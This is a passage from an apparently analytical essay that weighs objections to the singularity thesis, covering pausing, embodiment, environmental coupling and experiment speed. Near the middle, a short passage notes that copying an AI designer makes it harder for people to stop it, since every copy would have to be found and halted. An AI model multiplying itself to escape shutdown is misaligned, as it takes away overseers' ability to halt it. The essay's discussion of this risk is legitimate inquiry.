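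This seems to be strong evidence that people can't think for long in isolation from the world. The goggles would not have affected a computer running a proof search. But the students still had dull stimulation, including light, noise and an itchy bed, so they lacked only variety. They also knew that they were in an unusual experiment. Orne and Scheibe (1964), in *The Contribution of Nondeprivation Factors in the Production of Sensory Deprivation Effects*, put volunteers in an ordinary room for four hours with no sensory deprivation. Some of them had first signed a release form and seen an emergency alarm button. These volunteers reported more of the classic symptoms, and did worse on several tests, than those who had done neither. Expectation may therefore explain some of what happened at McGill, but it less easily explains why the students who wanted to plan an essay failed to do so.

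Even if one accepts the McGill results in full, they show that people need varied input to keep their minds working, a weakness computers don't share. A critic of the singularity thesis would have to show that people get something from the world, beyond facts, that makes them better at research. The McGill results are no evidence of that, because the students' thinking deteriorated in a way that a computer's would not.

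### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Isolation should matter least in mathematics, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 shows how far machines can get there. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The proof, which a computer has checked, establishes that their solutions can "blow up" under a smooth outside force, with speeds becoming infinite. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, without needing to observe any fluids.

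Together the agents ran for 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years. No person could have thought about the problem for that long, and no group of 10,000 mathematicians could have coordinated its work within four days. This fits Hinton's view that machines gain by sharing, but the number of agents doesn't prove that sharing was responsible. Ten thousand agents that never communicated would also finish sooner than one if the proof needed a lucky idea and each agent had a separate chance of finding it.

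The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how isolated the work was from other people. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool during the two months before, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

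Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can hear that a method looks promising without seeing the work. The computer check shows whether the proof is correct, but not where the idea came from. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force. This makes it more plausible that they had been pursuing a productive approach, but it gives no evidence of what OpenAI knew.

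If OpenAI is right, the agents still began with weights trained on generations of human mathematics, so they were isolated only in the sense that a well-educated mathematician working alone is isolated. If Buckmaster is right, the company was a little like Wegner's chess player, in that part of the skill it displayed belonged to somebody else. The connection could have carried very little information. At 12 bits a word, a ten-word hint about which method to try carries 120 bits, and on a problem that nobody had solved for generations, it might have helped more than many of the hundred years of computing.

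## Whether interruption separates computers from people

OpenAI could have halted its 10,000 agents on the second night of their work on the Navier–Stokes problem and restarted them a year later. If it had saved each agent's text and the state of the random-number generator used to pick tokens, the agents would have tried the same failed approaches and found the same proof as they did without the pause. A mathematician who stopped for a year would have forgotten a good deal.

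Interruption here means stopping a process and resuming it later. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) explains why this is easy with a language model. The model computes each token separately, so an operator can suspend it after any token, use the chips for something else, and resume later without changing what it writes. The operator can also suspend it between two messages in a conversation and, in principle, halfway through computing a single token. Nobody can do this to a child who is catching a ball. Shanahan adds that if someone could, the child would miss, because the ball would keep moving.

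A person paused while catching a ball would miss it because the ball keeps moving, and a paused robot would miss for the same reason. The claim that a brain cannot stop and restart is therefore separate from the claim that stopping would spoil its work. A ringing telephone interrupts in a different sense, by breaking in from outside. The objection in that case is that computers lack something people have.

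### Seth on brains and time

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth traces the difference to physics. In an algorithm, as in a Turing machine, only the order of the steps matters. A living thing has to keep repairing itself or it decays, and Seth thinks this ties a brain's activity to physical time. He also doubts that anyone could separate what a brain does from what it is made of. Some neurons apparently fire to clear the waste products of their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. If he is right, Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time fails at the first such neuron.

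This argument is about consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth defends the view that only living things can be conscious, and treats intelligence separately, as a matter of what a system can do. He says today's AI is arguably intelligent, at least in some ways. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano makes a similar argument about consciousness. He thinks a digital computer cannot have the feeling that time is flowing, because an operator can pause it without affecting the computation.

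The singularity thesis requires only that machines be intelligent, and pausing a program doesn't seem to make it less intelligent. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, repeat a question that Derek Shiller raised earlier. If someone paused a program for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience, would the experience last 1,000 years, or would the program feel nothing in between? This is a hard question for anyone who thinks programs can be conscious. But if someone paused a program for 1,000 years while it was designing a chip, the pause would only delay the design.

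Continuous time could still matter to intelligence if digital machines couldn't reproduce what brains do. In a chaotic system, tiny rounding errors grow until a simulation no longer follows the original. But *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) points out that the simulation can keep the same long-run statistics, and compares this to climate science. A machine can match a particular engineer by producing equally good designs, even if it doesn't reach the same idea at the same time.

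Seth extends his argument to intelligence in Freethink's *Why AI gets stuck in infinite loops — but conscious minds don’t*. After landing in Madrid, he watched an automated jet bridge repeatedly approach his plane and withdraw until a worker fixed the problem. Engineers could add a monitor to detect such loops, but the monitor might fail, so they would need a monitor for the monitor, and so on. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Seth hypothesizes that people escape loops because they constantly have to keep themselves alive, which makes them attend to what matters. He thinks AI based on Turing's kind of computation will always lack some intelligent behavior of this sort.

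Turing's proof supports this less than it seems to. It rules out a method that can always determine in advance whether a program will stop. The jet bridge only needed a rule to call someone after five failed attempts, and engineers build such timers into many machines. People can't solve Turing's problem either, but boredom or hunger interrupts them, much as a timer would. Seth could answer that a timer ends the loop without finding anything better to do, which is the hard part. That is true, but the proof doesn't show that machines must lack this ability. Agents that worked on an open problem for 88 hours and solved it evidently did not get permanently stuck.

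Seth concludes that AI able to match people at every cognitive task is even more unrealistic than before. Even if he is right, Good's loop doesn't require such an AI.

### Computers with deadlines

In some computers, the timing of the steps matters as well as their order. Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, use the example of Pac-Man on the Atari 2600, an early home games console. The television's beam drew one line of the picture every 63.6 microseconds. The console had no dedicated video memory, so the program had to describe the left half of the background before the beam started a line, then change the description before the beam reached the right half. Making the change too early or too late would spoil the picture. Because time was so short, the round dots of the arcade version became rectangles.

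If someone had paused the Atari's processor for a thousandth of a second, the beam would have drawn about 16 lines during the pause. The program would then have resumed in exactly the right state but drawn the wrong picture. Ritchie and Klein conclude that for some computers, correct timing is part of the task. They argue that computing when to act is different from reliably acting then, and that explaining the second requires looking at the hardware. This is their reply to an objection that could be raised, that a deadline is just another number and the problem is to compute an answer together with the time at which to give it.

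A robot that balances a pole shows what a pause can do. Suppose the pole is a meter long, with a weight on top, and is almost still at a small tilt $\theta_0$ when someone pauses the controller. While nothing corrects it, the tilt grows as

$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/L}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $L$ is the length of the pole. A tilt of 1 degree becomes about 2.5 degrees after half a second and 11 degrees after a second. When the controller restarts, its first push corrects a tilt of 1 degree, because that was the last reading it had. The computation has resumed perfectly, but the pole is falling.

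Ritchie and Klein, writing about cognition rather than consciousness, defend the idea that the brain computes. They argue that it may be a computer with deadlines, like the system that lands an airliner automatically. They are answering supporters of dynamical theories of cognition, who had argued that thinking happens in real time and computation does not. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), Buonomano also describes timing as a fundamental computation in brains. On this view, brains and some computers both work in real time.

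Whether a pause does harm therefore depends on the task. A pause ruins a landing whether a person or a computer is flying, but either can set a proof aside and return to it later. Most of the work in Good's loop can also be paused without harm, including laying out a chip and writing the code for a training run.

### Whether a brain can stop and restart

Dreamless sleep interrupts awareness, but it does not stop the brain, which Shanahan describes as a "maelstrom" of electrical activity even then. General anesthesia is more like pausing a program, because patients wake with their memories and skills, often with no sense of how long they were unconscious. But the brain normally stays active under anesthesia too, in a different pattern, and patients don't resume where they stopped. A patient who has counted down from 100 to 93 when the drug takes effect does not wake up and say 92, whereas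 a program paused at 93 would continue with 92.

To repair the aorta where it leaves the heart, surgeons may have to stop the patient's circulation altogether. They cool the patient first because a cold brain needs less oxygen. *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies that recorded electrical activity from the scalp during such operations. As the brain cools, this activity weakens and breaks up into bursts with longer and longer gaps between them, until it stops. According to *Brief review on systematic hypothermia for the protection of central nervous system*, it stops at an average of 17.5°C, measured behind the nose. Rewarming reverses the sequence.

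Patients often recover from this very well. In 2009, Percy, Widman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, reported on 29 people with intellectually demanding jobs. Surgeons had packed their heads in ice and stopped their circulation for 17 to 54 minutes, 27.4 on average. The patients rated the change in their abilities from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much improved), with 3 meaning "not much change". Their average was 3.01, compared with 3.09 for 21 similar patients who had aortic surgery without the arrest. Relatives, mostly spouses, gave the two groups average ratings of 3.00 and 3.03.

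The researchers had written to 45 patients, and the 16 who did not reply may have been doing worse. People are also poor judges of small changes in their own memory. In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, Chau, Friedman and colleagues instead tested patients before and after surgery. They found deficits in 11 of 29 patients with circulatory arrest (38%) and 13 of 33 without it (39%). The surgery evidently harmed some patients' memories, but the arrest did little or no further harm.

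Percy and colleagues' published summary doesn't mention electrical recordings, so it can only be inferred from other studies that electrical activity stopped in these brains. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, tried to record brain activity in 36 patients during the arrest and got usable data from nine. Six showed no activity, and three showed slow waves like those of deep sleep. None of the 35 patients interviewed afterwards remembered the pictures and words that a tablet had presented during the operation. Three guessed the words correctly, but they may have done so by chance, since the words were the names of common fruits (apple, pear and banana).

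If a person can return to a demanding job after cooling has stopped the brain's electrical activity, long-term memories don't depend on that activity being continuous. They must be stored in the brain's structure, much as a program is stored on a disk. This removes part of the alleged difference between computers and people, but we can't tell from these cases whether a train of thought could also survive, because the patients are already under anesthesia when the cooling starts.

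Seth's point about decay still holds, because the cells of a cooled brain stay alive and still need some oxygen. Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that surgeons have long considered circulatory arrest safe for at least 25 to 30 minutes, but mostly without checking by brain imaging. A trial described in the American College of Cardiology's *Cognitive Effects During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (2023) used imaging and found less gray matter and weaker connections between brain regions after surgery at every temperature, even though surgeons had kept some blood flowing to the brain. A program can stay on a disk for decades without such damage, and unlike a patient's brain, it can be restored from a copy.

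### Creatures of disturbance

Noë writes that the human animal is "a creature of disturbance". Something is always irritating us, and the irritation makes us change course and gives us something to care about. Without disturbance, he says, we would have no goals, games or language. One of his examples is the piano. Players have to adapt their hands and posture to it, but they never quite become extensions of the machine, and he thinks music comes out of that struggle. Conversation is similar, because we keep stopping to ask each other what we meant.

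Outside events also interrupt computers, often thousands of times a second. When someone presses a key or data arrive from the network, a device sends the processor a signal called a hardware interrupt. The processor finishes its current instruction, saves its place in the program and the numbers it was using, and runs a short routine to handle the event. It then restores what it saved and continues. An outside event has caused a stop and an exact resumption, so both senses of interruption apply. But this is nearly the opposite of what Noë means, because engineers designed the mechanism to leave the original work unchanged.

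An agent is easier to interrupt. If a customer changes her mind while an agent is booking her flight, the surrounding program can add her message to the text the model reads. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that message, so the agent may drop its plan and make another.

However, a machine can be redirected without caring about what it does. A thermostat responds when the room gets cold, but nobody thinks it cares about the temperature. People who care about a piece of work have feelings about how it turns out. They also notice when a result looks odd, return to it after a distraction, and put in effort that nobody asked for. Machines may well lack the feelings, but a designer's fondness for a chip doesn't affect how well the chip works.

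The behavior matters much more to Good's loop, and current models don't show it reliably. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, treated the empty runs in its pilot experiment for Epoch as a finding, whereas a researcher bothered by them would have wanted to know why they were empty. Of the evidence that bears on research, this is the best for Noë's view. But Epoch's graders could see the mistake, and developers can train models to avoid mistakes that graders can recognize.

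A machine researcher also may not need more interruptions from outside. Engineers close their office doors to think. The useful interruptions in research come mostly from the work itself, when a test fails or two measurements disagree, and the machine receives those through its tools.

### The first day at work

A program that resumes exactly where it stopped has also learned nothing in the meantime. Bostrom makes a related complaint in The Week, comparing AI to a recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Work published in 2026 has reduced this limit but not removed it. Tablan and colleagues' note-taking agents and Fan and colleagues' self-editing model both improved, but neither is much like an employee who gets better at a job for years.

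Bostrom's description fits a new session, but an operator doesn't always have to start one. They can save an agent at the end of its thirtieth day, along with the text of everything it has read and tried, and resume it the next day. They can also start every later project from that saved state. A company that hires fifty people has to train each of them, but it has to train a saved agent only once.

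How far this works depends on how much text a model can hold and use well. Some of what people learn on the job is hard to put into text. Reading six months of notes about the violin does not teach someone to play it. If research judgment is like that, saved agents will have the information but still judge like beginners until a developer trains the lessons into the weights. This training can happen once per round of Good's loop, so the limit mainly slows progress within a round.

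### Whether a stoppable machine is a worse designer

If a computation gives the same result however long its steps take, an operator can pause it for a year without changing the result. The operator can also move it to faster chips and get the result sooner, which the speed explosion relies on. By contrast, surgeons can stop a human brain for only about half an hour, at some risk, and nobody can make one think a thousand times as fast. Machines' indifference to time, which a critic might hold against them, is therefore one of their advantages as researchers.

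Copying is another advantage. Shanahan lists things that people can do to a language model's conversation but not to a human self, such as duplicating it, editing it, restoring the original if the edit goes wrong, and merging it with another. He is interested in how strange a self would have to be to survive this. For an engineer it is merely convenient. Suppose an agent has spent a week on a chip layout and reaches a step at which it succeeds one time in five. The operator can save it there and run 20 copies. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds with probability

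$$1-0.8^{20}\approx 0.99$$

The real figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The operator also has to recognize the successful copy, which is easier for a chip layout than for a research plan.

Saved states are especially useful when the goal is to improve the designer itself. A psychologist who gives a mathematician a hint cannot then see how the same mathematician would have done without it. With a saved agent, a researcher can test performance with and without the hint from the same starting point. But restoring a saved state resets only what is inside the computer. If the agent has already ordered a batch of chips, restoring an earlier state does not reverse the purchase.

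Being stoppable could hold a machine back mainly because somebody might stop it. A machine designer that can be paused at any moment will produce successors only as long as people allow it to. In Chalmers's terms, a decision to stop it would be a defeater. Copying makes such a decision harder to carry out, because anyone who wanted to end the loop would have to find and halt every copy.

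## Whether thinking depends on constant contact with an environment

While an AI agent is paused, its environment keeps changing. Prices change, people answer its emails, and its information is out of date when it resumes. Most engineers consider this a nuisance, but someone who thinks that cognition depends on environmental coupling (the continuous two-way influence between a thinker and its surroundings) would say that the pause removes part of the agent's thinking.

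People defend at least three claims about how thinking depends on an environment, and these vary widely in strength. The weakest is the knowledge claim, that thinking about the world requires knowledge that came from the world. The body claim is that thinking requires a body that moves and acts. The interaction claim is that thinking is a physical exchange with the surroundings that no computation can reproduce.

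Hardly anyone denies the knowledge claim, and a machine can acquire the necessary knowledge secondhand, by training on what people have written. If the body claim is true, Good's loop can't start until there are capable robots. Only the interaction claim would rule out the loop for computers altogether.

### Dreyfus and the taste of milk

Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do*, an attack on the AI of the 1960s, relies heavily on the body to explain why brains don't work by rules. Most of his examples concern recognizing patterns. If you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake, the first sip tastes like neither. It tastes like milk only once you hit on the right expectation, and then you can tell whether it is fresh or sour. Similarly, a beat is syncopated only as part of a rhythm. In both cases the whole determines what the parts are. Dreyfus thought that a digital computer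 had to work from definite parts to the whole instead, and that the number of calculations would become unmanageable.

Dreyfus took his account of how people avoid this from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that the expectation belongs to the body. According to Dreyfus, the body contributes three things that no program of the time had. It forms a partly vague expectation of what is coming. It anticipates a whole situation, which gives the details their meaning. And it carries a skill over from one sense or limb to another, so that someone can recognize a rough surface by hand, by foot or even by eye. People also pick up physical skills without working out any geometry, as when a baby waves an arm, happens to touch something, and does it again.

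He thought that putting a computer on wheels and giving it an arm would not help, because the program would still have to calculate everything from definite data. But his pessimism was limited to digital computers, and he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were sufficiently like ours.

Dreyfus wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a machine that would type out what people said to it, and that "further progress is unlikely". His reason was that people hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds, depending on the meaning they expect. For example, "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" are hard to tell apart without the rest of the conversation. Yet phones now take dictation from almost anyone, using neural networks that learn from examples and use the surrounding words to interpret each sound. Dreyfus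 was right that context affects how sounds are interpreted and that hand-written rules would not get far, but he was wrong that only something with a body could use context this way.

He was more successful in noticing the irony that computers had mastered logic but failed at abilities people share with animals. This is still partly true. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, note that AI remains good at chess and mathematics but needs enormous computing resources to grasp an object.

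The body also shapes human thought in ways Dreyfus did not discuss. Kelly points out that the gut's nervous system is a type of brain with its own mode of cognition, and concludes that "we think with our whole bodies." That may well be true of people, but it would take another argument to show that a machine needs a similar body to design chips.

### Watt's governor

Some philosophers doubt that cognition is computation. Tim van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, sums up a rival view with the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems". A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change together over time, such as the positions and speeds of the planets. Van Gelder presents this view as an open empirical hypothesis.

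His favorite example, from a 1995 article, is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. An engine has to run at a steady speed even though the steam pressure varies and the machines it drives start and stop. A computer programmer would divide the job into steps: measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to turn the steam valve, turn it, and start again.

Watt's device has no such steps. The engine spins a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with heavy balls on their ends hang from the top of it. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward, and a linkage closes the valve a little. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. At a steady speed, the arms make an angle $\theta$ with the spindle such that

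$$\cos\theta=\frac{g}{l\,\Omega^2}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $\Omega$ is the spindle's rate of turning in radians per second. With arms 30 centimeters long and a spindle that turns 60 times a minute, the angle is about 34 degrees. At 66 turns a minute it is about 47. So a rise of a tenth in speed lifts the arms a long way, the valve cuts the steam, and the engine slows. At every moment the speed is changing the angle and the angle is changing the speed. The psychologist François Tonneau summarizes van Gelder's point as being that the governor is a machine without representations, and that cognition is more like the governor than like a digital computer.

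Van Gelder's comparison may be right about people, but it doesn't establish the interaction claim. The equation above is easy to compute, and a computer can simulate the whole engine. It can also do the governor's job. A car's cruise control reads the speed many times a second and adjusts the throttle in the stepwise manner that Watt avoided, and passengers don't notice the steps. The governor shows that good control doesn't require computation, but it gives no reason to think that computation can't provide it.

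The comparison also leaves out much of what designers do. A governor responds only to the engine turning it, and if someone disconnects the spindle, the arms hang still. Designers think about engines that nobody has built, and for that they need something to stand in for the missing engine, such as a drawing, an equation or a mental image.

In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, a short reply to van Gelder, Melanie Mitchell expected a full account of cognition to use both computational and dynamical ideas. She thought the important question was how structures that process information can emerge in complex dynamical systems. A trained neural network is roughly an example of this, since a simple rule adjusts its weights for months until they carry out computations that nobody programmed.

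### Heylighen's brain in a vat

In his 2012 commentary on Chalmers, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued against the singularity on the grounds that intelligence depends on contact with the world. He used the philosophical example of a brain in a vat, kept alive in a tank with its nerves wired to a computer, and argued that no such brain could become superintelligent. In his view, a closed system that redesigns itself cannot become more intelligent, because it gets no new problems and no corrections.

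He still expected superhuman intelligence to emerge, but in a distributed form, from a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies that he calls the Global Brain. People and instruments in the network are in contact with the world and gather information, which computers store and process. Vinge had described something similar as one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence.

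Chalmers answers that engineers can give an AI a body and companions. This addresses the objection that an AI would be like a brain in a vat, but not the objection that thinking depends on a network of people and tools. In some ways, AI in 2026 fits the network view quite well. AI agents search the web, run software and answer to users, and people were still directing the research at Anthropic when METR studied it. If people have to be involved in every improvement, they will also limit how fast AI improves.

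But the proportion of people to machines in the network can change. A company can hand over tasks to machines one at a time, and Heylighen doesn't identify a point at which the network would have too few people left to be intelligent. If he is right, the network must keep its contact with the world, but cameras, laboratory robots and automated factories might provide that contact.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

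The most ambitious defense of the interaction claim is a book from 2022, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. They argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their reasoning. With the steps slightly condensed, it runs:

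1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
4. Complex systems cannot be modeled in this way.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term and give seven marks of a complex system. Among other things, its parts come and go and change their roles, energy from outside keeps it from settling down, and its behavior depends on its context. It is also chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start become large ones later. Chaos is especially hard to overcome. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 20 days, the time the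 error takes to double ten times. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behavior engineers can predict from physics and logic, and they say that all computers are logic systems.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Jonathan Simon (2024) grants for the sake of argument that some systems cannot be modeled at all, though he isn't sure how far this goes. NASA hit an asteroid 160 meters across at a distance of seven million miles, but it can't predict whether it will rain a month from now. Simon then finds two arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work and rejects both.

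According to one argument, brains cannot be computers because people cope in a world full of systems that nobody can model, such as markets, weather and other people, whereas a computer could cope only by modeling them. Simon replies that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means mastering such systems, people do not cope. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella because they cannot predict the weather, and most investors fail to beat the market. If it means muddling through, rules of thumb are enough, and computers can follow them.

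In the other argument, which is about emulation, Simon distinguishes between copying a particular brain and producing something of the same type. Forecasters can't say well in advance which houses a given hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. His other example is the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine. It could place beats only at fixed intervals, so it couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing, but musicians still made a lot of good records with it.

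Rapaport objects mainly to step 4. "Cannot" in that step might mean that no known mathematics is adequate, or that no possible mathematics is. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but most of their evidence supports only the first. They have no impossibility proof like Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. Instead, they survey existing methods and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who saw no prospect of better ones. But failing to foresee better methods does not show that they are impossible, since our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

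Rapaport also doubts that step 3 sets the right standard. A self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than people do, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety. All models leave things out, and he thinks they have to, because a creature that attended to everything could not act.

Landgrebe and Smith answered both critics in 2024. They deny that they ever asked for perfection, and say that nobody knows how to model, at any level of exactness, even a foraging parrot that solves a new problem without trial and error. They accept that the coping argument is flawed but disown it, because it refers to an environmental niche and they hold that people, unlike other animals, don't have one. On simulations, they argue that a program may produce output like that of a complex system without being one. ChatGPT's text, for example, resembles human text, but they hold that there is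 no intelligence behind it.

That last reply concedes most of what a defender of the singularity thesis wants, because Good's loop requires only the output. Landgrebe and Smith agree, for instance, that the program AlphaGo is better than people at the board game Go, but they don't call it intelligent because it can't solve problems of a new kind. They also say that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about its training material. This claim is about performance, and it now looks wrong, because models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so the proofs can't have been in their training text.

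Steps 2 and 3 look even weaker. Developers built today's systems without a model that predicts the brain, and they can't predict what their own systems will write. This is fairly common in engineering. Rapaport observes that Landgrebe and Smith themselves give steam engines as an example of something too complex to analyze fully, yet people built them.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. They define grounding as whatever ties symbols consistently to things outside the symbols. The word "hot" is grounded if something about heat constrains how its user applies it. They define embodiment as being present in physical space. A body provides grounding, but they think other things can too.

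On one account, anything that has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience is intelligent, so the question is whether any of these requires a body. Prediction requires neither a body nor grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone. Motivation requires grounding, because something outside the symbols has to make one state better than another. To understand causes, an agent must act and see what happens, but it can do this in a computer's file system. For example, an agent that deletes a file and finds that a program no longer starts has learned about a cause. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go show that learning from experience doesn't require a body either.

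Ma and Narayanan then imagine that someone tells an agent on a server to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent looks for websites where it can sell code fixes or data processing, tracks which work pays best, and does more of it. A cooperative person transfers the money and passes the checks that websites use to keep bots out, but contributes no ideas.

The agent in the example is not entirely without a body, because it uses the person's hands and legal identity. It needs little human help to sell code fixes, but it would need thousands of workers to build a chip factory. The arrangement looks like Heylighen's network, except that the agent does all the thinking.

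Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence is likely to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build. So far the reverse has happened, and the most capable systems of 2026 work with text and code. They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, the sense of how objects will move and break. Software can learn something about gravity from video, but very inefficiently. They reply that a being can be intelligent without physical intuition. That is true by their definition of intelligence, though someone who designs machine tools would probably need such intuition.

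Arguments for the singularity also assume that a computer's physical form does not affect what it computes. Michael Timothy Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks this repeats Descartes's mistake of separating mind from body. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so a claim that a program is highly intelligent is incomplete until one specifies what runs it.

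Bennett's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that theorists once believed no other agent could outperform. It is based on Solomonoff's mathematics of prediction and prefers the simplest explanation of what it has seen, meaning the one with the shortest program. But a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so the simplest explanation depends on the language. The choice of language leads to only a limited number of extra mistakes if AIXI just has to predict, but it can be disastrous if AIXI has to act, because an agent that begins with the wrong belief may never try the action that would correct it.

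Bennett moves from this to enactivism, the view that mind, body and environment are inseparable. On this view, a person who solves a sum on paper is thinking with the paper. He concludes that any system's hardware and surroundings limit how intelligent it can be, so AI will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised."

His work gives the interaction claim only limited support, because his formal system treats the entire environment as computational. In that system, a mind can be inseparable from its surroundings and still be computational. He also doesn't say how near his upper limit is, so a defender of the singularity thesis can accept it if it lies far above human ability.

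### Why experiments take time

Kelly raises a more practical objection in *Thinkism*. He accepts that people will probably build machines smarter than themselves, but says "not much" will happen the next day. He argues that believers in a sudden singularity confuse intelligence with work. He calls the idea that one can solve problems just by thinking about them well enough "thinkism."

Without experiments, he says, a machine "can have thoughts but not results." Nobody will find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Faster thinking also wouldn't speed up many experiments, because processes such as a cell's metabolism run at their own pace. A computer can run a simulated cell faster, but someone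 still has to test the simulation against real cells.

The claim that thinking depends on constant contact with an environment adds a time requirement to the knowledge claim. It is harder to dismiss than the body claim because it would apply to any kind of thinker.

Michael Anissimov, an advocate of the singularity thesis, replied in *Think Twice* (2013) that a better mind would need less data. Perhaps a machine could learn from ten experiments what people learn from a thousand. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. In one study, half the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits.

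The balloon is a fair example, although such things always look obvious afterwards. Napoleon is a poor example because the participants had seen him many times. They only needed the 168 bits to pick him out from the faces they already knew, and nobody could have learned from those pixels what he looked like.

Anissimov also argues that a machine could speed up experimentation by making experiments quicker and smaller, running many at once and choosing better ones. He describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. His case is strong, but running experiments in parallel does not remove the wait. Suppose a treatment for aging has five parts, each with ten possible versions, and the best version of each part depends on the choices already made for the others. Each trial on mice takes two years.

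| Method | Groups of mice | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Settle one part at a time | 50 | 10 years |
| Test every combination at once | 100,000 | 2 years |

The second method takes eight fewer years but needs two thousand times as many mice. Adding more mice can't bring the time below two years unless someone finds an early sign of aging that predicts the rest, and finding and checking such a sign also takes trials. Anissimov goes too far when he suggests that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds.

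He does have a good answer on simulation. Once people have checked a regularity against the world, they can use it as often as they like at computer speed. Engineers once designed bridges by trial and error, and now they rely largely on calculation. So the wait Kelly describes comes once for each new regularity, not each time someone applies it. This also makes Vinge's comparison between thought and simulation more plausible in well-understood fields.

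Kelly's examples are nearly all from medicine and physics, and his argument is weaker for AI research, where most experiments are computer runs. The supply of chips may limit the pace of these experiments, but metabolism doesn't. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligent machine would cure cancer in its first week, but it doesn't rule out a company improving its software quickly.

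### Chollet's octopus

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet objects, like Heylighen, to picturing intelligence as a "brain in jar" that someone could improve without regard to its situation. He argues that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together. He doubts that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would survive for more than a few days, and he adds that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence.

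In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky says he knows of no major writer on the subject who thinks problem solving can go on independently of its environment. He responds to the octopus example by suggesting that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly airplanes, or could write learning software to do it for them. He responds to the example of the children by arguing that evolution had no reason to make a brain that develops without company, since nearly all children had company. He adds that engineers may be able to solve problems that evolution never solved, just as they build vehicles with wheels though no animal evolved them.

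Their most interesting disagreement is about whether general intelligence exists. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that every intelligence is specialized, an octopus's for being an octopus and a human's for being human.

Yudkowsky answers with coins. One method of prediction always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is perfect for one particular coin and bad for most others. Another method, Laplace's rule, starts without a preference and learns. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives

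$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next coin flip is heads at 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads in a row, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Given enough flips, it comes close to the right answer for any biased coin. If the flips follow no pattern, neither this rule nor any other method helps. The no-free-lunch theorem gives such patternless worlds the same weight as ours. In a world with regularities, one method can be much more general than another. For example, humans can work on the Moon, where none of their ancestors ever went, but octopuses can't.

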